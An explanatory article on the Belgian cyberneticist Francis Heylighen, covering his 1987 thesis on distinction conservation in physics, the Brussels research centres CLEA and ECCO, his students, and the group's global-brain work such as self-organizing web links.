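# Francis Heylighen and the Evolution, Complexity and Cognition group in Brussels

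## Who is Francis Heylighen, and what did his 1987 thesis argue?

Francis Heylighen (born 1960) is a Belgian cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), the Dutch-speaking Free University of Brussels. He is known mainly for developing the idea that people, computers and the networks linking them are coming to work as one distributed intelligence, a "global brain". He came to this idea from physics. In his doctoral thesis, he asked how any system, including a scientist or a machine, can form a picture of a changing world and revise it. His later work on machine and collective intelligence grew out of that question.

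Heylighen's field, cybernetics, is the study of how living and artificial systems regulate themselves and pursue goals through feedback. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on or off according to the gap between the room's temperature and a set value. Self-organization occurs when order arises from the interactions of a system's parts, without a central designer or controller. In *Distinction Dynamics*, Heylighen counts biological evolution as an example, since mutation, mating and the environment each limit what survives and nothing directs the whole. A metasystem transition, a term coined by the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin, is the step in evolution at which a new level of control arises over previously separate systems. In *Scientific Publications Francis Heylighen*, an annotated list of his papers, Heylighen mentions the emergence of many-celled organisms and of insect societies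 as examples. He dates his first attempt at a theory of such transitions to a 1984 essay in Dutch about science, art, philosophy and mystical experience.

Heylighen comes from Vilvoorde, near Brussels. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *F. Heylighen*, he earned a degree in mathematical physics at the VUB in 1982 and a doctorate there in 1987, both summa cum laude. He defended his doctoral work as a physics thesis on 26 March 1987, and the Ghent publisher Communication & Cognition released it as a book in 1990, almost unchanged.

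### Two questions about change

*Representation and Change* (Heylighen, 1987) begins with the disagreement between two Greek philosophers, Heraclitus, who held that everything flows, and Parmenides, who held that change is an illusion. Heylighen reads Newtonian physics as closer to Parmenides than it looks, because although particles move, matter, space, time and the laws of nature stay fixed, and the laws determine every event in advance. Later physics undermined each of these assumptions, and Heylighen wanted a framework that could replace them while keeping the Newtonian ability to predict. His extended summary, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Representation and Change*, states the problem as two questions, "How can change be represented?" and "How do representations change?" Physics had long worked on the first and cognitive science on the second, and he thought one theory should answer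 both.

In his 1987 thesis, Heylighen defines a representation as an information-processing structure that a system uses to anticipate changes in its environment and adapt to them. Galileo's law of falling bodies is one example. Someone who knows the height of a tower can use it to calculate, without a clock, how long an object will take to fall from the top. Another example is a diner's knowledge of restaurants, which leads her to look for an empty table, expect a waiter and ignore the colour of the chairs.

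Both work by leaving things out. A representation as complicated as its object would take as long to run as the object, so it could not be used to predict anything. Every useful representation therefore sorts a huge variety of stimuli into a few classes and treats the members of each class as equivalent. Heylighen calls the separation of a class from everything outside it a distinction, and he takes distinctions to be the elements of all representations, in both physics and the mind.

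### The classical frame

Heylighen rebuilds classical mechanics level by level to find out what is special about it. He starts with objects, such as a planet. Predicates give objects properties, such as position. An object joined to a predicate makes a proposition, and the words "and", "or" and "not" combine propositions into a Boolean algebra, the ordinary logic in which every statement is either true or false. The most detailed propositions, which determine whether all the others are true, are the states of the system. Together they form its state space. A topology (a structure that defines which states are near one another) and a continuous time parameter turn a series of states into a path. Operators change one state into another, and they form a group, which means one can chain them and undo any of them. At the top level, dynamical constraints such as the conservation of energy select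 the operator that applies.

What these levels have in common, he argues, is that every distinction survives. If *f* is the change that a law produces, then for any two states

s₁ ≠ s₂ if and only if f(s₁) ≠ f(s₂).

Heylighen's criterion for a classical theory is distinction conservation, which means that distinct things stay distinct and no new distinctions appear as the system changes. Equal causes have equal effects, so the future can be predicted, and distinct causes have distinct effects, so the past can be recovered. In *Non-Rational Cognitive Processes as Changes of Distinctions*, he treats energy conservation as a special case, because two systems that start with different energies keep different energies. In the thesis, he also applies the criterion to observers, who must all agree on which properties an object has and which of two events came first.

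A system with four states, numbered 1 to 4, can show how the criterion works. Under one law, the system cycles from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1. The four states make six pairs, and the states in every pair are still distinct after a step. Anyone who knows the present state can work out both the next one and the previous one. Under a second law, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 1, while 3 and 4 stay where they are. Five pairs remain distinct, but the distinction between 1 and 2 is lost, so an observer who finds the system in state 1 cannot tell which of the two it started in. If the four starting states were equally likely, the state carried 2 bits of information before this step and carries 1.5 bits after it.

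Measuring an electron's spin, by contrast, can both create a distinction and destroy one. If an experimenter prepares many electrons identically, with spin up along a vertical axis, and measures their spin along a horizontal one, about half give one result and half the other. A single initial state has led to two outcomes, so the measurement has created a distinction that the preparation did not contain. Electrons prepared with spin down split the same way, so the measurement also destroys the distinction between up and down: an individual result no longer reveals how the electron was prepared.

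Heylighen (1990), in *Classical and Non-Classical Representations in Physics*, arranges the possibilities in a scheme and assigns the main physical theories to it:

| What happens to distinctions | Kind of mapping | Consequence | Theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conserved | One-to-one | Predictable, reversible | Classical mechanics |
| Some destroyed | Many-to-one | Predictable, irreversible | Thermodynamics |
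| Some created | One-to-many | Unpredictable, reversible | None |
| Some created, some destroyed | Many-to-many | Unpredictable, irreversible | Quantum mechanics, relativity theory, stochastic processes, quantum field theory |

### Where conservation fails

Between measurements a quantum system behaves classically by this test, since its equation of motion carries distinct states to distinct states. Measurement does not conserve distinctions, because different states can end in the same final state and the same state can end in different ones. Heylighen has a good counterexample to the common claim among physicists that quantum measurement is odd because it disturbs the system. An experimenter can measure the mass of a billiard ball by pushing it with a known force and timing it afterwards. The push greatly disturbs the ball, but the experimenter can still calculate its original motion because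 the push conserved every distinction. A device that sorts particles by spin makes one distinction visible but wipes out others, such as that between high and low momentum, and no calculation can recover them.

He attributes the loss to the measuring instrument. In a thought experiment of Niels Bohr's, a particle passes through a slit in a screen. If the screen is rigidly fixed, it shows the particle's position but not the momentum it received. If the screen hangs on weak springs, it shows the momentum but blurs the position. Recovering the lost information would require knowing the exact microscopic state of the screen. Because no apparatus can fully register its own state, this would take a second instrument, whose own unknown state would require a third, and so on.

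He tries to rebuild quantum probability from this. In classical statistics, two different complete states exclude each other, so a system in one has zero probability of being found in the other. For most pairs of quantum states, this probability is above zero. Heylighen proposes that each quantum state corresponds to a set of unobservable "infrastates", a term he borrows from the physicist David Finkelstein. Each infrastate describes a microscopic relation between particle and instrument. The sets may overlap, and the probability of passing from one state to another is the share of infrastates they have in common.

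Taken literally, that formula does not work. A counterexample is spin up along three directions in a plane, A, B and C, with 60 degrees between A and B and another 60 between B and C. Quantum mechanics gives a probability of 0.75 for passing between A and B, 0.75 between B and C, and 0.25 between A and C. The probabilities are the same in both directions, so the three sets must be equal in size. But A and C would each contain three quarters of B's infrastates, so they would share at least half of them, and their overlap could not be as small as 0.25. The idea could survive if the sets, or the weights of their members, changed with the preparation or the measurement, but the formula in the thesis does not allow for this.

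In relativity theory, the relevant distinction is between simultaneous and non-simultaneous events. No signal travels faster than light, so synchronizing two distant clocks requires exchanging signals that take time to arrive, and measuring that time requires clocks that are already synchronized. Observers therefore have to choose a convention, and different conventions make different pairs of events simultaneous. The order of cause and effect between events that a signal can connect is the same for all observers.

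Relativity fits the criterion less well than quantum measurement does, because the states of a relativistic system don't merge or split over time. The distinction varies between observers, and relativity counts as non-classical only because Heylighen requires distinctions to hold for all points of view as well as for all times.

Irreversible processes are the clearest example. Gases that start in very different arrangements spread out to the same equilibrium, much as the four-state system merges 1 and 2, so the final state no longer shows how they started. When a flow of energy keeps a system far from equilibrium, one state can instead lead to several. Heylighen extends this to the mind. People who live beside a railway lose a distinction when they stop noticing the trains, and people gain one when they learn that one of two similar mushrooms is poisonous. Learning therefore also fails to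 conserve distinctions, so a theory that could describe how distinctions are created and lost would address both of his questions, covering non-classical physics and the revision of representations together. He calls such a theory an "adaptive metarepresentation".

Heylighen also suggested that the impossibility of circular information transfer explains why an instrument cannot send itself complete information about its own state and why, in relativity, no event can send a signal to itself. He speculated that the second law of thermodynamics might follow from it too, but offered only an analogy and no derivation. He wrote that unifying quantum mechanics and relativity would need a completely new formalism.

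### An algebra of distinctions

The formal part of the thesis starts from George Spencer-Brown's *Laws of Form*, a 1969 book that derives logic from the single act of drawing a boundary. If a pair of square brackets represents the boundary, two rules govern it. Brackets inside brackets cancel, so `[[ ]]` equals nothing, and two pairs side by side equal one pair, so `[ ][ ]` equals `[ ]`. If brackets mean "not" and placing expressions side by side means "or", these become the familiar rules that a double negation cancels and "p or p" is just "p". With variables added, the system is equivalent to Boolean algebra.

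Processes then become morphisms, maps from one Boolean algebra to another that preserve "and" and "not". A classical process is an automorphism, a map of the algebra onto itself that loses nothing. The system with four states has 16 propositions, one for each set of states, and 24 automorphisms, one for each permutation of the states. Merging states 1 and 2 loses the distinction between them and leaves only 8 propositions. A map that does not fill the larger algebra it goes into leaves some distinctions there undetermined, which Heylighen interprets as creation. The most general morphisms both lose and create distinctions. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, each of them can also be read as the replacement of one classical representation by another, so the same mathematics describes both a physical process and a change of mind.

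By his own account, it was only a sketch. To describe quantum states, he had to add another relation, orthogonality, which holds between states that a single measurement can tell apart with certainty. He admitted that the meaning of this relation within the algebra was "not very clear yet". He also had no precise rule for when new distinctions arise.

He tried to supply that rule in later papers under the name "distinction dynamics". Variation recombines existing elements and so creates distinctions, and selection removes the unstable combinations. In his example, it takes twelve numbers to fix the positions and orientations of two separate magnets, but only six once they snap together and move as one body. A classical model cannot represent this change because its state space is fixed. He concedes that the principle behind the theory, that stable things survive and unstable ones do not,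 is a tautology, but defends it as a rule for rewriting descriptions, useful in the way that the laws of logic are. He also argues that the equations of chaos theory create no real distinctions, because they only magnify differences too small to measure. He leaves aside the mathematics of a theory that could describe real creation and instead sketches a computer program for solving problems.

### Explanation or redescription?

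The framework usefully separates disturbance from loss of information and shows why prediction and reversibility can fail separately. Its claim to define what counts as classical is weaker. Principia Cybernetica Web's *About "Representation and Change"* describes distinction conservation as "necessary and sufficient" to mark off classical theories. Heylighen's 1990 argument for sufficiency goes through the standard non-classical theories and finds a lost or variable distinction in each, so it depends on that list being complete. The criterion also excludes much of what engineers call classical, because it fits only frictionless, idealised mechanics. For example, marbles released at different points in a bowl all come to rest at the bottom because of friction, which merges their states.

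Much of the rest redescribes known physics in a common vocabulary. Heylighen takes the quantum formalism and the speed limit of light as given and shows where distinctions disappear in them. He derives no new measurable result that would distinguish his account from another. This is not necessarily a serious flaw in a work on foundations, which aims to remove paradoxes, but it gave physicists little to test.

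It is hard to establish how physicists and philosophers judged the thesis. In the preface to the 1999 web edition, Heylighen mentions only that several readers had told him how much they appreciated it. He published the follow-up papers mostly in journals of cybernetics and systems theory. His publication list includes one dispute, but it concerned a related proposal and is not evidence of how the thesis was received. Heylighen had proposed a "structural language" for physics, in which each element gets its meaning only from the elements it is connected with. The systems theorist Lars Löfgren objected that no language can completely describe its own interpretation. Heylighen replied in 1992 that he accepted this limit, but that an open-ended network of distinctions could partly overcome it by continually extending its descriptions.

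### From physics to cybernetics

In the preface of January 1987, Heylighen describes a change of field. He had begun with the conceptual puzzles of quantum physics, working under Jean Reignier in the VUB's department of theoretical physics, where the physicist Dirk Aerts greatly influenced him. He concluded that the puzzles were really about knowledge and that physics lacked the concepts to treat them. So he turned to cognitive science, with help from the philosopher Leo Apostel's circle in Ghent and Luc Steels's artificial intelligence laboratory in Brussels. He wrote that, if asked for a label, he would choose systems theory, a close relative of cybernetics.

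Ten years later, *Bootstrapping knowledge representations* (Heylighen, 1997) gave more weight to artificial intelligence. Heylighen had started the structural language around 1983 as a description of space and time. Reading about AI persuaded him that the language might be most useful for representing knowledge, and AI's limitations then led him to cybernetics. He objected that most AI programs treated knowledge as a mirror of the world, with one symbol for each outside thing. A program has access to the world only through its own inputs, so it cannot check whether the mirror is accurate. The programmer has to choose the symbols and add new ones by hand whenever the existing ones are not enough.

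That criticism fitted the hand-written symbolic systems of the time. Heylighen allowed that incompleteness would be no real obstacle if a model could learn, so the objection has less force against systems that form their own representations from data. In cybernetics he found the view that a system builds its knowledge by trial and error and keeps whatever fits with the rest of its experience. He called this process bootstrapping, in which concepts help to build each other and structure grows without anyone supplying it from outside. In 1987 he co-organised a conference on self-steering systems at the VUB, where he met the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask. In 1988–1989 he spent a short period in Amsterdam in a research programme that Pask helped to lead. There he wrote a prototype program, the CONCEPTORGANIZER, that let users record their knowledge as a network of linked concepts. His interest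 in conceptual networks also led him to join Turchin and Cliff Joslyn in founding the Principia Cybernetica Project, an attempt to build a cybernetic philosophy collaboratively by computer.

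## Which posts and institutions did he build his career on, and who worked there?

Heylighen stayed at the VUB when he changed fields. Principia Cybernetica Web lists him there from 1982, the year he took his first degree. From 1983 he worked there as a researcher for the Belgian National Fund for Scientific Research (NFWO), which pays individual scientists to work at a university. The fund gave him a permanent post in 1994, and the VUB made him a research professor in 2001.

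His other base was the Center Leo Apostel (CLEA), a research centre that opened at the VUB in 1995 with the physicist Diederik Aerts as founding director. Sources conflict on Heylighen's title there. Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, listed him as an associate director in 1996, while Principia Cybernetica Web called him "co-director" in 2003. In June 2018 he wrote on his home page at the time, *Francis Heylighen*, that he would "soon" direct the centre, so he must have become its head after that. He has been research director since a merger in 2024, although CLEA also uses the title "scientific director". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in his profile *Francis Heylighen*, places him at the centre from 1982, but it did not open until 1995.

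### A centre paid for with a prize

Leo Apostel (1925–1995) was a Belgian philosopher and logician who taught at Ghent and the VUB. His circle in Ghent had helped Heylighen with his thesis. According to CLEA, Apostel received the Solvay prize for his life's work and gave the money to the VUB to set up a centre that would work across disciplines. He wanted it to combine the results of the sciences and humanities into a coherent worldview, to counter ever narrower specialisation. Heylighen had proposed his own transdisciplinary research centre in a 1988 article, but CLEA traces its founding to Apostel, and nothing indicates that the article played a part.

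CLEA prefers the word "transdisciplinary" to "interdisciplinary" because fields that begin between two disciplines, such as molecular biology, often become new disciplines with boundaries of their own. Its researchers are supposed to start from a question and learn whatever specialised knowledge they need to answer it.

In 1995 the new centre organised "Einstein meets Magritte", a large university-wide conference on the VUB's 25th anniversary, at which scientists, philosophers, writers and artists discussed science, nature, human action and society. The proceedings fill eight books. CLEA's early programme was nearly as broad. Its entry in the Flemish research register, researchportal.be's *FORMER_Centre Leo Apostel*, lists eight themes, including the evolution of complexity, the differences between science and art, time and space in science and society, and "interactive statistics".

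Heylighen's interests account for only part of CLEA's work. His group there studies how complex and intelligent systems evolve and organise themselves. Aerts and his colleagues use the mathematics of quantum theory to model how people combine concepts and make decisions, and CLEA's conferences at the Shanghai World Expo in 2010 and at the VUB in 2017 both had "entanglement" in their titles.

### ECCO and the Global Brain Institute

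In 2004 Heylighen named his side of CLEA the Evolution, Complexity and Cognition group (ECCO). Complexity Explorer's directory entry *Evolution, Complexity, and Cognition Group (ECCO)*, in the group's own words, mentions an informal history going back many years before that and members on four continents. One earlier circle was the Global Brain Group, an email forum that Heylighen founded in 1996. It started with about ten scientists who had published serious work on the idea of a global brain. As Goertzel recalls, they were "not particularly chatty", so the group began to admit others whom the original members approved.

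The Global Brain Institute followed in 2012, with Heylighen as its first director. CLEA's *global brain and the future information society* credits the institute to a "substantial donation" from the foundation of the technology investor Yuri Milner, but gives neither the sum nor the number of years it was meant to last. Heylighen still listed himself as the institute's director in 2018, but his current VUB profile, *Francis Heylighen*, does not mention it.

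ECCO is part of CLEA, which is part of the VUB. CLEA describes the Global Brain Institute as its own creation, while P2P Foundation's *Global Brain Singularity*, a wiki page about a book from the group, places the institute within ECCO. Both can be true, and the difference was small in practice because Heylighen directed ECCO and the institute, and some researchers belonged to both.

A private donor also funded later work on related ideas. According to CLEA's *human energy project*, the Kacyra Family Foundation funds the centre's part in an international project on the noosphere, the "sphere of thought" around the Earth. Public money paid for Heylighen's position, but private gifts started CLEA, created the Global Brain Institute and supported the noosphere work that followed. Private funding lets a group work on subjects that ordinary grant panels might consider too speculative, but it also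 ties junior posts to the interests of a few donors.

### The 2024 merger

In 2024 the VUB combined CLEA with its Centre for Logic and Philosophy of Science (CLPS), which the philosopher Jean Paul Van Bendegem had founded in 1998. CLPS worked mainly on how mathematicians practise mathematics and on the history of early modern science, especially Newton. The combined group kept the name CLEA, according to CLEA's *Latest events* page. The philosopher of science Karen François, who had managed CLPS with three co-directors since 2018, became general director. In *Karen François*, she calls the new body CLEA-CLPS and Heylighen its "research contact", a more modest title than the one he uses.

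The Flemish register lists the old CLEA as closing a year earlier, on 1 January 2023. It also gives the centre's start date as 1 January 1970, which is 25 years too early, so CLEA's own closing date is safer to use.

ECCO survived the merger, but it now seems to be mostly a name for the people around Heylighen and for a series of working papers, with little activity clearly separate from CLEA's. Heylighen calls it CLEA's "associated research group" and directs its research as well. CLEA lists the ECCO seminars among its earlier series, but the VUB research portal includes an ECCO working paper from 2025, a 16-page guide by Heylighen to organising ideas for papers and dissertations. Vidal, a philosopher who joined as one of Heylighen's doctoral students, still introduces himself as a member of ECCO.

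### The doctoral students

*Francis Heylighen's PhD Students* lists ten people whose theses Heylighen had supervised or was supervising in March 2008. The countries given are those where they took their first degrees.

| Student | First degree | Subject of the thesis | Status in March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johan Bollen | Psychology, Belgium | Websites that adapt to the way people navigate them | Defended 2001 |
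| Bertin Martens | Economics, Belgium | The role of cognition in economic development and institutional change | Defended 2004 |
| Carlos Gershenson | Computer science, Mexico | Design and control of self-organizing systems | Defended 2007 |
| Leor Gründlinger | Computer science, Israel | Collective intelligence in online election markets | Stopped 2001 |
| Klaas Chielens | Linguistics, Belgium | The spread of hoax virus warnings | In progress |
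| Mixel Kiemen | Computer science, Belgium | Simulated agents that innovate by using objects "improperly" | In progress |
| Marko Rodriguez | Computer science, USA | Decision-support systems for a whole society | In progress |
| Clément Vidal | Philosophy, France | Evolutionary theories of cosmology | In progress |
| Shwetambhara Sabharwal | Psychology, India | The influence of relationships and emotions on how people categorise things | In progress |
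| Erden Göktepe | Political science, Turkey | The emergence of new actors and institutions in international relations | In progress |

Heylighen supervised ten students from six disciplines. He couldn't be an expert in all their subjects, and he acknowledged that his role varied a lot. He worked very closely with Bollen, while Martens worked mostly alone and got feedback on the final dissertation. Several students had a second supervisor, who in Bollen's case was the psychologist Frank Van Overwalle. Gershenson, in *Carlos Gershenson*, names Aerts and Bart D'Hooghe alongside Heylighen.

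Bollen has had the most prominent career of the group. He left for Old Dominion University in Virginia in January 2002, moved to the Los Alamos National Laboratory in 2005, and later became a professor of informatics and cognitive science at Indiana University. He is best known for research linking the mood of Twitter messages to stock prices. He kept ties with the Brussels circle, and in 2006 he published a paper with Rodriguez on measuring the status of scientific journals. Gershenson, who had come to Brussels after a master's degree at Sussex, went on to the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México.

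Vidal joined CLEA in July 2007, according to the Flemish register (researchportal.be, *Clement Vidal*), and is still a VUB researcher. He spent a year in 2022–2023 as a visitor at Berkeley's centre for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Kiemen returned to CLEA in February 2025 to present a decade of research on how new phenomena arise.

### The later circle

The Global Brain Institute brought in people with less conventional academic backgrounds. David Weinbaum, who also goes by Weaver, led engineering teams in the Israeli army and at the software company Mercury Interactive before becoming a doctoral researcher at the institute, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* pages. The foundation also lists Viktoras Veitas, a business graduate from Vilnius, as a research assistant at the institute and a doctoral student of artificial cognitive development. Both also belonged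 to ECCO.

According to researchportal.be, Cadell Last joined CLEA in October 2014. Springer published *Global Brain Singularity*, a book based on his VUB thesis, in 2020. Evo Busseniers had been a member since February 2012. The researchportal.be page for Busseniers lists a 2023 paper with Heylighen that uses networks of reactions to model how living systems produce themselves and come to know their surroundings.

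Others did more of the organising. Marta Lenartowicz is CLEA's director of education, and in 2016 she and Heylighen introduced a special journal issue on the global brain. Tomás Veloz chaired a conference on the noosphere and the Global South with Heylighen in December 2024. Shima Beigi organised that conference and has given CLEA seminars on a less technology-centred kind of smart city.

Few of these people can have had a long-term post at the VUB under Heylighen. In its overview of members, CLEA separates researchers, who are VUB employees or doctoral students, from "affiliated researchers", who contribute without being employed there. An affiliation can last decades. The psychologist Liane Gabora was a member from October 1998 to March 2025, according to researchportal.be's *Liane Gabora*. CLEA says its international network allows it to compete with much larger institutes. Its size is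 hard to state because a person can belong to CLEA for years while another institution pays their salary.

### Seminars, teaching and journals

CLEA uses terms from its own research to describe its management, calling it "distributed, democratic, self-organizing" and dependent on trust and quick, informal communication. But it also has directors and paid support for them, including a coordinator, Nathalie Degraide. Members hear about new initiatives through a mailing list.

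The seminar is the group's most regular shared activity. CLEA holds about twenty a year, or one in most weeks of term. A speaker presents for about an hour and the audience discusses the talk for another hour. Because the audience comes from many fields, CLEA asks speakers to avoid technicalities. Between 8 and 20 people usually attend in person, and many of them continue the conversation at a café on campus. Since 2013 CLEA has put most of the recordings on YouTube, where a typical seminar gets a little over a hundred views and the most popular ones several thousand. One CLEA page gives the start of the series as 1995, when the centre was founded, and another gives it as 2002.

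The subjects are as mixed as the membership. CLEA's *All events (since 2021)* lists talks on Isaac Newton's theological manuscripts, universal basic income and female Islamic preachers in Egypt. The Newton talk was a joint seminar with CLPS, and in August 2026 the merged group hosted a workshop on the philosophy of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Apostel had asked for this variety. It also means that most listeners at any seminar are not specialists in its subject, so the discussion is better suited to finding connections between fields than to catching technical mistakes.

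ECCO and the Global Brain Institute each had a working paper series, where members could circulate ideas before or instead of sending them to a journal.

CLEA also offers an interdisciplinary doctorate and a postgraduate programme, the School of Thinking, which was recruiting for its 2025–2026 edition in summer 2025. In 2018 Heylighen taught an introductory course on complexity and evolution and was preparing two more, in Dutch, for the following year. He now teaches four courses, mostly to philosophy students: Complexity and Evolution; Mind, Brain & Body; Technology & Society; and Effective Thinking. He puts his lecture notes online for free. He has also helped supervise master's theses, including one on the body as a metaphor for society and one on the meaning of chronic pain.

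Researchers at the centre edit two academic journals. Aerts edits *Foundations of Science*, and Alexander Riegler edits *Constructivist Foundations*, which deals with the view that people construct their knowledge instead of copying it from the world. Heylighen co-founded a third, the *Journal of Memetics*, which published research on how ideas replicate and compete from 1996 until it closed in 2008. Editing journals gives a small centre influence over which questions count as respectable in its field. Even after peer review, a paper by a CLEA member in a CLEA journal, such as Heylighen's 2025 article on curiosity, awe and wonder in *Foundations of Science*, is weaker evidence of outside approval than the same paper would be in an outside journal.

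### What the figures measure

CLEA reports that it has about 40 researchers and has produced more than 1,800 peer-reviewed publications. Over 25 to 30 years, that is roughly 60 to 70 publications a year, or between one and two per researcher if the group was always about that size, which is a steady but not extraordinary rate. The total covers the whole centre, including Aerts's work on quantum structures, so it doesn't measure the output of ECCO or of research on the global brain. CLEA also reports that at least ten present and former members have over 1,000 citations each, and that former members hold tenured posts at universities including Oxford, British Columbia, Indiana and Amsterdam. These citations and posts are better signs of quality than the publication count because they depend on the judgement of people outside Brussels.

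Heylighen is highly cited for someone who has worked mostly outside the large disciplines. In June 2018 he reported nearly 9,000 citations on Google Scholar and an h-index of 50, meaning that 50 of his publications had at least 50 citations each. He now reports over 14,000 citations and an h-index of 59, from some 200 publications. More than a third of his citations have come since 2018.

Citation counts are less informative about what readers took from Heylighen's work. Google Scholar includes self-citations and counts citations in theses and working papers as well as journals. People may also cite a work to disagree with it or just to acknowledge a definition. Heylighen has written about quantum mechanics, happiness, formal language, gifted people and the coordination of insects and humans, so his total doesn't measure support for any one theory. Rankings also depend on the measure used.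 Bollen, his former student, had over 21,000 citations in 2024, about 50% more than Heylighen has now, but an h-index of only 47, because a larger share of Bollen's citations went to a few very famous papers.

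## What did the group produce on the global brain?

The global brain, the group's best-known idea, grew out of an attempt to write philosophy by computer. Valentin Turchin wanted to turn his theory of metasystem transitions into a complete philosophical system with many authors. In 1987 he came into contact with Cliff Joslyn, a systems theorist and software engineer, who suggested writing it as hypertext, a network of linked texts, and collaborating by email. Joslyn tells this history in Heylighen's *Workbook of the 1st Principia Cybernetica Workshop* (1991). Turchin and Joslyn founded the Principia Cybernetica Project in 1989 and posted a "Cybernetic Manifesto" to a mailing list. Heylighen, who had been working on a similar philosophy and plan, was among those who replied, and he became the third editor in spring 1990.

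The name refers to *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell used mathematical methods to examine the foundations of mathematics. The editors wanted to do the same for cybernetics. They believed that ideas, like organisms, evolve through variation and selection, so they planned to let many contributors propose concepts, recombine them and keep the ones that held up.

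The project held its first workshop in Brussels in July 1991. Its website followed in 1993, when the Web was almost new, with addresses at the VUB and later at Los Alamos. In *Foundations and Methodology for an Evolutionary World View*, Heylighen (2000) counted some 2,000 linked documents and thousands of readers a day. He left open how much of the content was new and how much came from earlier thinkers, and thought the real novelty was in combining it. By the time Goertzel wrote his profile, only Heylighen was still concentrating on the project. Turchin was spending most of his time on his own research and a software company, and Joslyn was busy with data analysis.

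### A web that learns from its readers

On an ordinary website, authors decide which pages to link and can only guess what readers will want next. Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen proposed basing the links on the paths readers take. They borrowed the idea from Hebb's rule in neuroscience, by which connections between brain cells grow stronger when the cells are active in close succession.

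Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, give every link a strength and change it by three rules:

- **Frequency:** when a reader moves from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- **Symmetry:** the same move adds 0.3 to the reverse link, from B to A.
- **Transitivity:** when a reader goes from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.

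The frequency rule can only strengthen links that readers already see. The other two rules introduce new links, and the frequency rule then separates the useful ones from the useless. Suppose a site has three pages, A, B and C, and all links start at zero. Two readers go from A through B to C. A direct link from A to C then becomes visible, and two more readers take it.

| After | A→B | B→C | A→C | B→A | C→B | C→A |
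|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 (A, B, C) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Reader 2 (A, B, C) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Reader 3 (A, C) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Reader 4 (A, C) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After four readers, the shortcut is the strongest link on page A, although no author created it. Repeating the process can shorten a path of any length, even though each step uses only information about pages at most two clicks apart.

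Bollen and Heylighen tested the rules on words. They took the 150 most frequent nouns from a large sample of English text and gave every possible link between them a small random strength. A visitor saw one noun above a list of the ten words most strongly linked to it and chose the word they associated most closely with it. The program then updated the link strengths and showed the chosen word with its own list. Two runs, three months apart, each attracted over 600 volunteers, who made about ten choices on average. The paper's abstract mentions "several thousands" of participants, but the detailed account gives about 1,200. Only the second run used the symmetry rule.

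The network organised itself quickly. At first, the list for "mind" began with "table", "order" and "figure". After 4,200 choices it began with "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". A cluster analysis of the second run found nine groups of related words, one of which consisted of "building", "office", "work" and "room". The groups from the two runs overlapped by 76%, even though the runs started with different random links and used different volunteers. At least 6 of the 20 strongest links in the second run had gained strength through symmetry or transitivity before visitors chose them directly.

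The first run also had a problem that the authors called the "attractor effect". Almost every path ended in one dense cluster of words. Words outside it got few visits and so never acquired good links. The symmetry rule reduced the effect by creating links back out of the cluster.

The result is real but modest. Bollen and Heylighen had asked volunteers to pick the closest association, whereas people reading a website click for many other reasons. Bollen and Heylighen judged the clusters by whether they looked sensible, and warned that two runs were too few to show that the outcome was stable. The experiment did not measure whether such links help anyone find information. Bollen (1994), in *Johan Bollen*, inferred that benefit from the assumption that people store knowledge as a network of associations.

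Extending the method to the whole Web would have required changes to the Web's protocols. A server could see which page a reader had just come from, but transitivity also requires knowing the page before that. Links were embedded in the text of documents, so a program could not easily add new ones. Readers can also find a page disappointing, so the system would have to detect when they went back immediately. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs* describes a later version that would reward a link according to how interesting readers found the two pages it connected.

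It is unclear how much the group used the method, even on its own website. In 2000 Heylighen listed self-organizing links among the site's innovations, but Goertzel wrote that the experimental systems had not yet gone live there because of the limits of Web software. Heylighen later confirmed that nobody had applied the algorithm to the Web as a whole.

One worry is that popular links will crowd out original ones. Bollen and Heylighen replied that authors' own links would stay untouched and that specialised pages attract specialised readers, whose choices would produce specialised links. This answer is good for obscure subjects but weaker for pages with a mixed readership, because people tend to choose from the top of a list. In the experiment, only about one visitor in four asked to see more than the first ten words.

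### From memory to thought

A network of weighted links is only a memory, and in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) wanted to add something like thinking through spreading activation. A search would start at a few pages and spread along their links in proportion to each link's strength. Pages reached from several directions would score highest. In the word network, activating "building", "work" and "paper" together brought up "office".

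Their main example is a dog that keeps licking a mirror. A keyword search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" would miss a document about animals that like to touch glass. Spreading activation could find it by moving from "dog" to "animal", "mirror" to "glass" and "licking" to "touching". At a still higher level, the Web would discover rules that nobody had entered. For example, if most recorded mirror-licking dogs had the same nervous disease, it could infer that the licking was a symptom.

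Heylighen and Bollen thought this approach avoided the main obstacles to AI, because millions of users would supply the common-sense knowledge that programmers could not write by hand. But they said it would need extensive testing. They also asked whether individuals would agree to such close ties to a system they only partly controlled, and thought it impossible to predict whether shared knowledge would lead to shared goals.

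### The argument for a planetary transition

By 2007 Heylighen had a general theory of why a global brain should emerge. His *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* starts from competition. Those who can achieve more with less tend to win, so moving goods, energy and information takes less effort over time, which he compares to a fall in friction. He estimated that a letter carried on horseback for a month transmitted about 0.03 bits per second, while the best optical fibres carried billions.

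Lower friction also brings more people into contact, so they get in each other's way more often. Heylighen calls this "social friction" and thinks that evolution reduces it too, often without anyone planning it. The mechanism is stigmergy, coordination through traces left in a shared environment. An animal crossing a field flattens the grass, which makes the same route easier for the next animal, eventually forming a path. Once the network of paths is stable, it mostly determines where the animals go, and the shared medium has become what Heylighen calls a "mediator".

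He then applies this to the Internet, where traces are easy to leave and keep. Some traces can be used to rank what already exists, as in Google's original ranking method, PageRank, which scores a page by the links other people have made to it. People can also build on each other's traces to create something new, as when strangers improve each other's sentences on Wikipedia. Heylighen expects the Internet to develop from a passive medium into a mediator for humanity as a whole. He regards this as a metasystem transition, comparable to the emergence of many-celled organisms.

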